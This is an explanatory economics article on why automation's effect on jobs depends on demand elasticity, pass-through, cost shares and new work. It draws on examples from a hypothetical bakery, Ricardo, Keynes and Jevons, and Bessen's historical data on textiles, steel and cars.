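# How growing demand and new kinds of work offset jobs lost to automation

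## How can an economy replace the jobs that machines take?

Automation is the use of a machine or computer program to do work that people did before. It has greatly reduced the share of people employed in some kinds of work. About 41 percent of American workers produced food in 1900 and about 2 percent did in 2000, but this decline did not leave the country with mass unemployment. Susskind (2025), in *The Economics of Work and Technology*, reviews a few centuries of alarm about machines, from the Luddites who smashed equipment in the Industrial Revolution to the protesters who set fire to driverless cars in San Francisco. He concludes that there has so far always been enough work for people to do, and that when there was not, technology was not the cause.

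The usual explanation is that machines that remove jobs also lead to changes that create jobs. Cheaper goods sell in larger numbers, buyers spend what they save on other things, and new kinds of work appear that need people. These changes are not guaranteed to make up for the lost jobs, and how far they do varies a great deal from case to case.

### Some terms

A *task* is one activity in production, such as kneading dough or taking a customer's order. An *occupation* is a set of tasks. A baker, for example, kneads dough, shapes loaves, watches the oven and perhaps serves at the counter. An *industry* is a group of firms that sell similar products. The baking industry employs drivers and accountants as well as bakers, and accountants work in other industries too.

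Machines take over tasks far more often than whole occupations, so economists now define *automation* as a machine or program doing a task that people used to do, such as a supermarket's self-checkout scanning groceries. In *augmentation*, technology makes what workers produce better, more varied or more useful, as an ultrasound scanner does for a midwife, and this can raise demand for their work.

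*Productivity* is output per worker, or per hour of work. A barber who goes from two haircuts an hour to three becomes 50% more productive. The *labour share* is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. It might be 70 cents of every dollar in a hairdressing salon and 15 cents in an automatic car wash.

The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Economists call demand "elastic" when this figure is above one and "inelastic" when it is below one. If a café cuts its prices by 10 percent and sells 15 percent more coffee, the elasticity is 1.5, so demand is elastic. If a grocer cuts the price of salt by 10 percent and sells 1 percent more, the elasticity is 0.1, so demand is inelastic. The *income elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when buyers'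 income rises by one percent. If a family's income rises by 10 percent and it buys 1 percent more potatoes and 20 percent more restaurant meals, its income elasticity is 0.1 for potatoes and 2 for restaurant meals.

### The arithmetic of employment

The number of people at work in an industry, or in a country, is

employment = output ÷ output per worker.

A bakery that sells 2,000 loaves a week, with each baker making 100, needs 20 bakers. If a machine lets each baker make 200, the bakery needs only 10 bakers for the same sales, and it has to sell 4,000 loaves to keep all 20. More generally, for small changes, the growth rate of employment is roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of output per worker.

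The same calculation works with hours in place of workers. From the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.3 percent a year, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew by 2.7 percent a year, so hours worked grew by the difference, 0.4 percent. In manufacturing, output per hour grew by only 0.3 percent a year, and hours fell because output hardly grew, not because automation surged.

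The fraction is true by definition, so it cannot explain why output keeps up with productivity in some places and falls behind in others. To explain that, it helps to trace where the money goes.

### A town with one bakery

In this example, the bakery is in a town of 100 workers, who each earn $400 a week and spend all of it. Twenty of them are bakers. For simplicity, wages are the bakery's only cost and the new machine is free. Each baker makes 100 loaves a week without the machine, so a loaf costs $4 to make. With the machine, each makes 200, and the cost falls to $2. Bakers in the next town have the machine too, so competition pushes the price down to $2 as well.

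People now buy more bread, and sales rise from 2,000 loaves to 2,600, which takes 13 bakers. The old sales would have needed only 10, so the extra sales save three jobs. But a town can eat only so much bread, and seven of the 20 bakers still lose their jobs. To keep them all, the bakery would have had to sell 4,000 loaves, which happens only where demand is elastic enough.

The town's weekly bread bill has fallen from $8,000 to $5,200. That leaves $2,800 for haircuts, café lunches and shoe repairs, enough to pay seven people $400 a week each. The town still has 13 bakers and the 80 people who worked in other jobs, and the seven new barbers, cooks and cobblers bring the number of workers to 100.

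The number of jobs stays the same because every dollar stays in the town and becomes somebody's wage. Suppose instead that people spend $1,200 of the $2,800 on phones that robots assemble abroad. The haircuts and lunches then support four jobs, and three bakers are still out of work. New kinds of work can help them. One starts baking for customers with allergies, another teaches weekend baking classes, and the third decorates cakes from customers' photographs. Nobody in the town did any of this for a living before, and people like it enough to put off buying the phones.

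Economists use *new work* to mean kinds of jobs that are specific enough to have their own title and that did not exist, or were too rare to record, in an earlier period. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) takes its examples from the U.S. Census Bureau's list of job titles. The bureau added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Many new titles, such as "drama therapist" and "conference planner", did not arise from new machines.

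This example leaves out the bakers' own spending. The $2,800 that customers save on bread equals the wages the seven bakers lost. If the bakers stop spending as soon as they lose their jobs, shops lose about as much in sales to them as they gain from everybody else, and nobody hires. Spending across the whole town has to hold up while the bakers look for work. They may draw on savings or unemployment pay, other people may borrow more, or a central bank may cut interest rates so that firms invest. Without something like this, new jobs elsewhere can take a long time to appear.

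Who benefits from the lower cost also matters. *Pass-through* is the share of a fall in production cost that reaches buyers as a lower price. If the bakery has no rival nearby, its owner might cut the price only to $3. The cost has fallen by $2 and the price by $1, so pass-through is one half. Bread sales rise by less than they would with full pass-through, the owner keeps $1 on every loaf, and the labour share of the bakery's income falls from 100 percent to two-thirds. That profit creates work for builders if the owner spends it on a second shop, but it creates no work if it sits idle.

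### The lump of labour

People who worry that machines will leave too little work are often told that they have fallen for the "lump of labour" fallacy. The phrase comes from David Schloss, a British economist who visited factories, mines and workshops to study how employers paid their workers, and who described the fallacy in *The Economic Review* in 1891. He was writing about workers who feared that doing more would leave less work for others. His book *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*, which repeats the argument, describes a dockyard worker who made washers and had about doubled his daily output since switching to piecework. The man was uneasy about this and told a visitor, "I am taking away the work of another man." A labourers' union in Bradford had a rule against doing double the required work because, it argued, this kept other members unemployed.

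Schloss thought such rules rested on the belief that "a fixed amount of work exists, which has to be done", so that the more one person does, the less is left for everybody else. He called this belief untenable and compared it with the popular objection to machinery. No clear thinker, he wrote, would make jobs for the unemployed by replacing the steam plough with an iron one, then the iron one with a wooden one, and finally by scratching the ground with the fingers.

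The amount of work is not fixed. In the bakery town, it changed when the price of bread did. But economists have since used the phrase in arguments far removed from the dockyard. Schloss said expressly that the length of the working day was a separate matter, and he thought an eight-hour day highly desirable. Walker, in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, traces how later economists accused people who wanted shorter hours to spread jobs of committing the fallacy, although those people had repeatedly denied believing in a fixed amount of work. Walker also compared three economics dictionaries, which agree on what the fallacy is but give different reasons why it is wrong. One cites the link between wages and the demand for labour, another the government's power to stimulate the economy, and the third new wants and new industries. Any of these separate mechanisms can be weak at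 a given time.

The refutation proves that the amount of work can grow, but it leaves open whether people will do the added work, and at what pay. Autor and colleagues note that Schloss gave no explicit reason why there should always be more work. They add that modern theory supplies one, which is that higher productivity makes consumers richer, and because consumers never run out of wants, the demand for labour has no ceiling. The last step is weak, because consumers want goods, and labour is only one way of making them. The demand for labour rises in proportion to productivity only if labour's share of income stays constant, as it roughly did for much of the twentieth century. Since the early 2000s that share has fallen substantially in many industrial countries, and in the United States by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth of its earlier level. By the third quarter of 2026, the U.S.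 share stood at 52.7 percent on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Employment and pay need not fall when labour's share of income does. If output grows by half while that share slips from 60 to 54 percent, total pay still rises by 35 percent, but workers can no longer count on pay growing as fast as output.

Susskind goes further with what he calls the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". HRM Online reports an example from one of his talks: satellite navigation now makes human drivers better at their work, but once software does the driving, it will only make the software more efficient. Extra demand for journeys would then be extra demand for machines. Something like this has already happened on British farms. *A brave new workless world*, a review of his book in strategy+business, reports that farm output rose almost fivefold over 150 years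 while the number of people employed fell. Displaced farm workers did find jobs in other industries, but Susskind worries that machines may one day do the extra work there too. Schloss's argument does not rule this out.

### Ricardo and Keynes

Two of the most influential economists in history took up the question before computers existed, and neither gave an entirely comforting answer.

In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, using an accounting example to explain why he had been wrong about machinery's effect on workers. He had long held that labour-saving machinery benefits everyone. Suppose, he had reasoned, that improved machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, while demand only doubles. Some stocking-makers lose their jobs, but the capital that employed them still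 exists, and its owners want a return on it, so they will use it to hire people to make something else.

David Ricardo described a capitalist who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessaries, with which he pays his workers. Each year they produce necessaries worth £15,000, of which £13,000 restores the fund for wages and £2,000 is profit. One year he sets half the men to build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000 profit, he has £5,500 left to pay workers. His capital is still £20,000, but the fund for wages has shrunk by more than half. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harms them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

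Ricardo's example assumes that wages come out of a stock set aside beforehand, an idea later economists gave up. Ricardo himself qualified the example, writing that inventions arrive gradually and that cheaper goods make it easier for owners to save and so to hire again. He also opposed discouraging machinery because he thought capital would only go abroad. The example still shows, more narrowly, that an owner can have good reason to install a machine even when it leaves less for workers, so a machine's profitability is no evidence that workers gain.

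John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during a slump. He defined it as unemployment that arises because ways of saving labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He thought new uses would catch up, and called the problem "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He also partly blamed the troubles of the day on the banking system, which was keeping interest rates from falling fast enough.

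His long-run forecast, however, assumed that people would eventually prefer more leisure to more goods. He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a century, and thought people would by then have met their basic needs. A fifteen-hour week would share out the remaining work. Shorter hours can preserve jobs because each worker produces less, so any given output requires more workers. But hours have not fallen nearly that far. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, they stopped falling in the 1980s, and most of the productivity gains since then went to the well-off.

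### An industry, an economy and a person

In the bakery town, employment in baking fell from 20 to 13, while total employment stayed at 100. These figures don't show what happened to the seven bakers.

A group of workers can have interests that conflict with those of society as a whole. The British economist Philip Wicksteed observed in *The Common Sense of Political Economy* that each group of workers has an interest in a society that is rich in everything except what the group itself supplies. Bakers who resist the dough machine may therefore understand their own position very well, even if the town as a whole eats better because of it. They commit a fallacy only if they also claim that the whole town will lose work.

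The new jobs also don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. The café that opens with the bread money may hire an 18-year-old school-leaver, while a 55-year-old baker stays at home or takes a cleaning job at half the wage. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) calls it frictional technological unemployment when enough jobs exist but people cannot take them because they lack the skills, live in the wrong place or cannot see themselves in that kind of work. He calls it structural technological unemployment when an economy has too little work for people to do, however willing they are to move or retrain.

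Economists can measure how baking fared by counting bakers on payrolls, and how a town fared by its employment rate. To learn what happened to a 55-year-old baker, they have to follow the same people from year to year. A town's employment rate can recover completely because young people go into other trades, even if the older workers who lost their jobs never earn their old wage again.

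## When does cheaper output create more jobs in the automated industry?

In the bakery town, the price of bread halved but sales rose by only 30 percent, so seven of the 20 bakers had to find other work. Sales would have had to double for all 20 to keep their jobs.

### The condition in its simplest form

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works it out for an industry in which wages are the only cost and firms compete with one another. Each worker earns a wage w and makes A units, so a unit costs w ÷ A to make. Competition pushes the price p down to that cost:

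p = w ÷ A

Buyers want a quantity D(p), which depends on the price. To make it, the industry employs L workers:

L = D(p) ÷ A

Now let A rise by 1 percent. Each unit takes 1 percent less labour, which on its own would cut employment by 1 percent. But the price also falls by 1 percent, and buyers purchase η percent more, where η (the Greek letter eta) is the price elasticity of demand. For each 1 percent gain in productivity, employment therefore changes by

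η − 1 percent.

With an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by half a percent. With an elasticity of 1 it stays the same, and with an elasticity of 2 it rises by 1 percent.

The effect on jobs compounds as productivity gains get larger. The table shows the bakery when each baker's output doubles and the price drops from $4 to $2, assuming the elasticity stays the same over that price range.

| Elasticity | Loaves sold per week | Weekly spending on bread | Bakers |
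|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 2,000 | $8,000 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2,828 | $5,657 | 14 |
| 1 | 4,000 | $8,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 8,000 | $16,000 | 40 |

The town's 2,600 loaves correspond to an elasticity of about 0.4. The threshold is exactly one because wages are the only cost. Every dollar customers spend on bread goes to a baker, so the number of bakers rises only if total spending on bread (the spending column) rises.

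Bessen points out that faster technical change speeds up job losses where demand is inelastic and job growth where it is elastic, as long as machines do not replace people completely. He expects demand to be elastic where a technology meets large unmet needs. The elasticity tends to shrink as a product becomes cheap and buyers have most of what they want.

Nobody yet knows how much unmet demand there is for office work. The economist Torsten Slok has argued that AI will expand demand for legal, consulting and financial services. Fortune (2026) weighed this argument against the possibility that clients already buy most of the memos and financial models they want, in which case firms would use AI to do the same work with fewer people.

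### When firms keep part of the saving

The simple condition assumes that the whole saving reaches buyers. A firm with market power, meaning it can charge more than its costs without losing all its customers, may keep some of the saving.

Suppose the elasticity of demand for bread is 1.5. If the price falls to $2, the bakery sells about 5,660 loaves and employs 28 bakers, eight more than before. If an owner with no rival nearby charges $3 instead, the bakery sells about 3,080 loaves and employs 15 bakers, five fewer than before, even though customers are just as responsive to price.

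If a 1 percent fall in cost lowers the price by φ percent, employment changes by φη − 1 percent for each 1 percent gain in productivity, where η is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore grows only if η exceeds 1 ÷ φ. If φ is one half, η has to exceed 2.

Market power does not always raise the threshold. A shop that always adds 25 percent to its costs cuts its price by 1 percent when its costs fall by 1 percent, so φ is still one. Its customers pay more than they would in a competitive market, but the price falls by the same percentage. The threshold does rise for a shop that adds a fixed $1 to a loaf costing $4. If the cost falls by 1 percent, or 4 cents, the shop takes the full 4 cents off its $5 price, a cut of only 0.8 percent. The elasticity of demand therefore has to exceed 1.25, even though the shop passes on the whole saving.

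### When an occupation is only part of the cost

A real bakery also pays for flour, ovens, rent, drivers and counter staff, so better tools for bakers lower the price of bread much less than they lower the cost of baking. The economists Alfred Marshall and John Hicks derived rules for how the demand for one input depends on the demand for the product. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, proves the underlying formula, which applies to changes in wages.

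A productivity gain lowers labor costs much like a wage cut. If a baker shapes 1 percent more loaves an hour for the same pay, the bakery pays about 1 percent less to shape each loaf. So it helps to measure baking by work done rather than hours. Let s be the bakers' share of the bakery's costs, and let σ (sigma) be the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of baking work to other inputs rises when baking work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to them.

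When baking work becomes 1 percent cheaper, the cost of a loaf falls by s percent, where s is baking work's share of that cost. The price falls by the same percentage. Sales then rise by sη percent, where η is the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent cut in price, and the bakery needs sη percent more of every input. Economists call this the scale effect.

The bakery also makes each loaf with more baking work, which is now cheaper, and less of everything else. This is called the substitution effect. The ratio of baking work to other inputs rises by σ percent, and the extra baking work must exactly make up for the reduction in other inputs. Baking work per loaf therefore rises by (1 − s)σ percent, and other inputs per loaf fall by sσ percent.

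Together, the two effects raise the demand for baking work by sη + (1 − s)σ percent. But each baker now does 1 percent more of it, so the number of bakers changes by

sη + (1 − s)σ − 1 percent,

if wages and the prices of other inputs stay the same. When bakers are the whole cost, s is 1 and the formula shrinks to η − 1.

Suppose bakers account for a fifth of a bakery's costs (s = 0.2), demand for bread is elastic (η = 1.5), and the bakery cannot easily swap baking for other inputs (σ = 0.5). A 1 percent gain in the bakers' productivity lowers the price of bread by 0.2 percent, which raises sales, and with them the demand for baking work, by 0.3 percent. The bakery also substitutes baking for other inputs, which adds another 0.4 percent. Demand for baking work therefore rises by 0.7 percent, but each baker does 1 percent more, so the number of bakers falls by 0.3 percent. Employment falls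 even though demand is elastic, because the other four-fifths of costs do not fall. The number of bakers would grow only if the elasticity of demand exceeded 3.

Higher productivity can reduce the number of bakers and still raise total employment in the industry. Demand for the industry's other inputs rises by s(η − σ) percent for each 1 percent rise in the bakers' productivity, or 0.2 percent in this example. Suppose those inputs are all people on the same wage, so that a firm of 100 has 20 bakers and 80 other staff. If the bakers become 10 percent more productive, the firm loses 0.6 bakers and gains 1.6 other workers on average, for a net gain of about one job. Under these assumptions, total employment in the industry rises whenever η exceeds one, because substitution only moves work from one group to the other.

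Substitution can also increase employment in an occupation. With the same share of costs but η = 0.5 and σ = 2, the formula gives +0.7. Buyers respond little to lower prices, but the occupation grows because it takes over work that other people used to do. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) describes such a case in publishing. Designers used to draw a page and send it to typesetters, who pasted it up and redid it after each round of corrections. Page-composition software let designers do this themselves, and publishers employed more designers and fewer typesetters.

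Bessen found a similar pattern across American occupations from 1980 to 2013. At the average level of computer use, an occupation's own use of computers was associated with employment growth of about 1.7 percent a year. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers more, which reduced the net figure to about 0.45 percent a year. These are associations, so something other than computers may have caused the growth.

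A larger share of costs does not necessarily protect an occupation. Angrist's *Notes on Labor Demand* (2017) shows that a larger share strengthens the response only when η is greater than σ. Job growth also depends on the supply of labor and other inputs. If a growing bakery trade drives up shop rents, bread prices fall by less and the trade hires fewer people than the formula predicts. If bakers are scarce, some of the gain goes to higher wages for existing bakers instead of new jobs.

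Substitution alone rarely prevents job losses. Hamermesh surveyed estimates of the substitution part of the formula, (1 − s)σ, for labour as a whole, and put it between 0.15 and 0.5. That is well below one, so employment falls unless higher sales make up the difference.

### When machines take over some of the tasks

The calculations so far apply when automation makes each worker faster at the whole job. But often a machine takes over some tasks completely and leaves the others as slow as before. Suppose machines take over 30 percent of the labour time needed for a product, at no cost, and the elasticity of demand is 2.

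If labour is the whole cost, the price falls to 70 percent of its old level. Sales rise to 1 ÷ 0.7², or about 2.04 times their old level. Each unit needs 70 percent of the old labour, so employment rises by about 43 percent (0.7 × 2.04 ≈ 1.43).

If labour is half the cost, and other costs per unit stay the same, the price falls only to 85 percent of its old level. Sales rise to 1.38 times their old level, and employment falls 3 percent, to 0.7 × 1.38 = 0.97 times what it was. In both cases, the machines do the same work and demand has the same elasticity.

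The cost of the machines has a similar effect. If labour is the whole cost before automation, but the machines cost half as much as the wages they save, the price again falls by 15 percent and employment by 3 percent.

A different condition applies when a machine gets better at work it already does. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes an analyst who writes reports with software. Ten units of the analyst's time and ten of software produce ten reports. An AI upgrade then doubles what the software can do. The same hours now produce 13.3 reports if software is a poor substitute for the analyst (σ = 0.5) and 14.8 if it is a good one (σ = 5).

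Output rises more when software can easily replace analysts, but their jobs are then at greater risk. Under Hamermesh's formula for how one input's price affects demand for another, each 1 percent fall in the cost of the software's work changes demand for analysts by (1 − s)(η − σ) percent. Here s is the analysts' share of total cost, η is the percentage rise in demand for reports when their price falls by 1 percent, and σ measures how easily software can replace analysts. If analysts and software each make up half the cost and η is 1.5, demand for analysts rises by 0.5 percent when σ is 0.5 and falls by 1.75 percent when σ is 5. Demand for analysts rises whenever η is greater than σ, so it can rise even when demand for reports is slightly inelastic, if software is a poor enough substitute for analysts.

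When AI can do the same jobs as people, demand may have to grow more than the simplest condition for job creation requires. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms hire both people and AI workers. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, which would meet that condition, unemployment still rises by 7.2 percentage points. About three-fifths of the lost jobs come from firms hiring fewer people, and the rest from layoffs.

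Unemployment rises by only 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4 and by 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8. AI does about a third of the work in every case. Firms use AI workers to fill new positions when sales grow fast enough, and to replace people otherwise. The exact figures depend on how the simulation sets up hiring and firing, so they are not a forecast for any real industry.

### What Jevons said about coal

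People who expect AI to create jobs in the work it speeds up often cite the *Jevons paradox*, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount used. It comes from the British economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote his book on coal when members of the House of Commons feared that Britain might exhaust its supply (Clark and Foster 2001, *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*).

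In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase total coal use, though many people hoped they would make the coal last longer. He reasoned that when a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, iron-making becomes more profitable, investors build more furnaces, and the price of iron falls. Sales then rise until the larger number of furnaces more than makes up for the coal each one saves. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal consumption had risen tenfold, so their output of iron must have grown more than thirtyfold.

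The reverse happened with Thomas Savery's early steam engine. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". The engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to use.

This is the elasticity condition with coal in place of labour. Jevons did not apply it to household fires, which burned about a third of all coal, and thought that most of the coal saved there would stay saved. His Scottish figures do not separate the effect of cheaper iron from other causes of rising demand for iron in those decades.

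Jevons applied the argument to labour before he applied it to coal. He wrote that new machinery puts labourers out of work for a time, but that demand for the cheaper products eventually increases employment. He said that seamstresses, for example, had often earned much more since the sewing machine arrived, though he gave no figures. But a few pages later he predicted that a more efficient engine would lead machines to replace even more hand labour. Cheap power could thus increase the use of coal while reducing the need for some workers.

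Jevons's arithmetic also applies to labour if people are still needed for part of the work. In his example, each additional furnace still burned coal. By contrast, English ironmakers once used charcoal, and Jevons described how their growing trade threatened the country's forests, but after they switched to coal, making more iron no longer required more charcoal. Coal itself later faced substitutes such as petroleum and hydroelectric power, and Clark and Foster consider underestimating them Jevons's chief mistake.

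### When machines take over the whole job

Higher sales create more work for people in an occupation only if machines have not taken over all of it. Employment can therefore grow until automation is complete and then drop abruptly. If labour is initially the only cost, machines are free and the elasticity of demand stays at 2, employment doubles when machines take over half the labour time, reaches ten times its original level when they take over 90 percent, and falls to zero at 100 percent. No real elasticity would stay constant over such a range, but the example shows why a job can be mostly automated and still employ more people than before. Nineteenth-century machines removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, and the number of weaving jobs still grew, according to Bessen.

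Few occupations were completely automated in the second half of the twentieth century. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 U.S. census to 2010 and found that most still existed in some form. Some, such as boardinghouse keepers, had disappeared because demand fell, and others, such as telegraph operators, because their technology became obsolete. Only elevator operators had disappeared largely because of automation.

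The count is a poor measure of how many jobs automation destroyed. Census officials merge occupations that become too small, and Bessen traced those that had been renamed or absorbed into a broader category, so an occupation can remain in the count after losing most of its workers. He also used the list to question predictions of complete automation. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, with other specialists, classed 37 occupations as fully automatable with the technology of the time, including accountants and bank loan officers. Three years later, none of the 37 had been completely automated, though three years is a short time to test such predictions.

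In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 percent. Gans discusses this remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. For a profession such as law to keep everybody busy this way, people would have to buy ten times as much of its work. If lawyers' time is half the cost and AI is free, the price falls by 45 percent, and demand would need an elasticity of almost 4. With an elasticity of 2, people would buy 3.3 times as much legal work as before, and two-thirds of the jobs would disappear. Gans adds that the remaining work may grow, since a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend more time on strategy and offer a better service.

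*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which a failure in one task can ruin the whole result, so the value of the output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a worker has ten hours for five tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the five qualities. Spending two hours on each task gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If a machine does one task at a quality of 1, the worker can spend 2.5 hours on each of the other four, and output rises to 1 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 39. The worker becomes more productive even though the machine is worse at its task than the worker was. This leads to more jobs only if customers buy enough of the better or cheaper product.

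The number of tasks in a job also affects how close it is to complete automation. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on the economist Alex Imas's Substack, compares truck drivers with management consultants. A consultant whose slides are drafted by AI still has to analyse data, talk to clients and coordinate a team, while a long-haul driver mainly drives. Firms have more reason to automate the last remaining task in a job, because they save the whole wage only when no tasks are left for the worker. Companies such as Aurora Innovation already run driverless trucks commercially on limited routes.

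Bessen limited his argument about AI to ten or twenty years for two reasons. The first is that AI might eventually replace people completely in many more occupations. The second is that, even without that, if AI quickly makes services such as health care and finance much cheaper, buyers may soon have most of what they want. Further gains in productivity would then reduce employment in those industries.

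## Why did jobs in textiles, steel and cars rise for decades and then fall?

American textile mills and steelworks added jobs for decades, as car plants did later, while machines steadily cut the labour needed for each yard, ton or vehicle. Employment in all three industries then fell. In 1958 the mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers, and the steel industry more than 500,000. By 2011 the mills had 16,000 left and steel had 100,000. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) tried to explain both the rise and the fall with a single account of demand.

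Jobs rose and then fell because of a change in how much more people bought, since the pace of technical change hardly varied. Output per hour in cotton textiles grew by about 3 percent a year in the nineteenth century, when jobs were multiplying, and by 2.9 percent a year over the whole period from 1820 to 1995. During the nineteenth century, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the hours of work needed to make it more than tripled. Later gains of the same size brought only small increases in sales.

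### Why buyers stop responding

The explanation starts with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who wrote about the price of stone in 1844. When stone becomes cheaper, people who already build with it save money, and others start using it in place of brick or wood, or to pave roads. Buyers value each use differently, so a lower price makes more uses worth paying for.

Bessen writes that the average American adult had one set of clothing in the early nineteenth century. As cloth got cheaper, people bought a second set and a third, and eventually curtains and upholstery. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, so further price cuts created few new uses for cloth.

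Suppose the uses of cloth have values spread evenly between 0 and b dollars a yard, and people buy cloth for every use worth more than the price p. They then serve a share (b − p) ÷ b of all uses. A price cut of 1 percent, or 0.01p, adds a further 0.01p ÷ b. Compared with what people already buy, that is an increase of p ÷ (b − p) percent, so the price elasticity of demand is

η = p ÷ (b − p).

When the price p is close to b, the value of the most valuable use, people buy the good for very few uses and the elasticity of demand is very large. When the price is close to zero, so is the elasticity. The elasticity equals one when p is b/2, so if wages are the only cost, employment peaks at that price.

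The table shows a town that would use 1,000 yards of cloth a week if the cloth were free. The most valuable use is worth $10 a yard, and a weaver earns $100 a week.

| Yards per weaver | Price per yard | Yards sold | Elasticity | Weavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | $8 | 200 | 4 | 16 |
| 20 | $5 | 500 | 1 | 25 |
| 50 | $2 | 800 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 100 | $1 | 900 | 0.11 | 9 |

Bessen proves that demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it not only when values are evenly spread, but also for several common distributions, including the bell curve. If an industry's price is already below that threshold when automation begins, the industry loses jobs from the start.

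### Fitting the model to two centuries of data

To test this, he needed data on consumption and productivity over a very long period. He measured consumption per person by adding net imports to production and dividing by the population, counting cloth in yards, raw steel in tons, and cars and trucks in units. He assumed that the values of a product's different uses follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. He then statistically estimated three numbers for each product: the most that a person would ever buy, the middle of the bell curve and its width. With those numbers fixed, predicted consumption changes only with output per hour, which stands in for how cheap the product is relative to wages.

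The slope of each curve gives the elasticity at any date. These are the values at the two ends:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The curves account for at least 98 percent of the variation in consumption per head. Combined with population, working hours and imports, they also match the rise and fall of employment well, except during the Great Depression, the Second World War and the last years in textiles and steel.

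On the fitted curves, hours of work per capita peak when consumption reaches about a quarter of its ceiling in cotton, half in steel and 70 percent in cars. Nobody could have known those ceilings in advance. The values people place on cars vary less than the values they place on cloth, so a given cut in car prices brought in many buyers at once, and employment grew faster in cars than in cotton even though productivity grew more slowly.

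Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough estimates", and his model leaves out substitutes, the business cycle, new products and much of the effect of trade. The early figures are especially uncertain. The cotton elasticity is for 1810, but the cotton data in the regression begin in 1820. The 1910 car count comes from Wikipedia, and Henry Ford's assembly line arrived three years later, so the 1910 observation is far from the next one. The data also aren't adjusted for quality, so a 1910 car and a 2007 car each count as one vehicle.

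The close fit is limited evidence, because many smooth curves will fit two series that both rise for a century. A plain quadratic explains 98 percent of the variation for cotton and steel and 90 percent for cars. Cause and effect may also run both ways, since strong demand can itself raise output per hour, and Bessen's checks in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run* found weak signs of this in cotton and cars. But all three elasticities fall a long way, and a test rejects the hypothesis that they stayed constant. Bessen adds that the economic historian Robert Zevin had separately guessed an elasticity of about 2.5 for early cotton. The evidence supports a decline in the elasticities well, but it doesn't establish their exact values.

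### Trade, substitutes and rising incomes

Imports are another obvious possible cause of the fall. Bessen used his curves to estimate the job losses without any trade. Textile mills lost 334,000 production jobs between 1950 and 2011, and the curve predicts a loss of 238,000, or 71 percent. For steel, it predicts 361,000 of the 450,000 jobs lost, or 80 percent. Trade, the recession and perhaps changing tastes account for the rest.

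The curve explains only about a third of the 104,000 jobs that the mills lost between 1995 and 2011. Clothes sewn abroad drove American clothing factories out of business, and the mills lost their customers. Imported cloth mattered less, since net imports in 2005 equalled only 8.9 percent of domestic output. Imported clothes also distort the data, because the cloth in them does not count as cloth consumption, so the estimates of textile demand stop at 1995. Imported machinery and metal goods cause the same problem for steel, where the estimates stop at 1982.

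As these industries grew, some of the new demand came from people switching from an older product. In Philadelphia in 1820, wool cost 75 cents a pound and cotton sheeting 15 cents. Steel rails became cheaper than iron ones by 1883, which ended the production of iron rails. American factories' output of carriages, buggies and sulkies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921. He argues that the old products faded too quickly to distort his curves, and that seems reasonable. But the switch matters more for jobs, because some of the work in car plants replaced work at carriage makers, and a count of car workers alone doesn't include those losses.

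The model assumes a fixed set of uses, so new uses can delay the peak. Population growth can also delay it, because employment may keep rising for some time after the elasticity falls below one if there are more buyers every year. Zevin attributed most of the early cotton boom to settlers in the American West, along with higher incomes, growing cities and cheaper transport.

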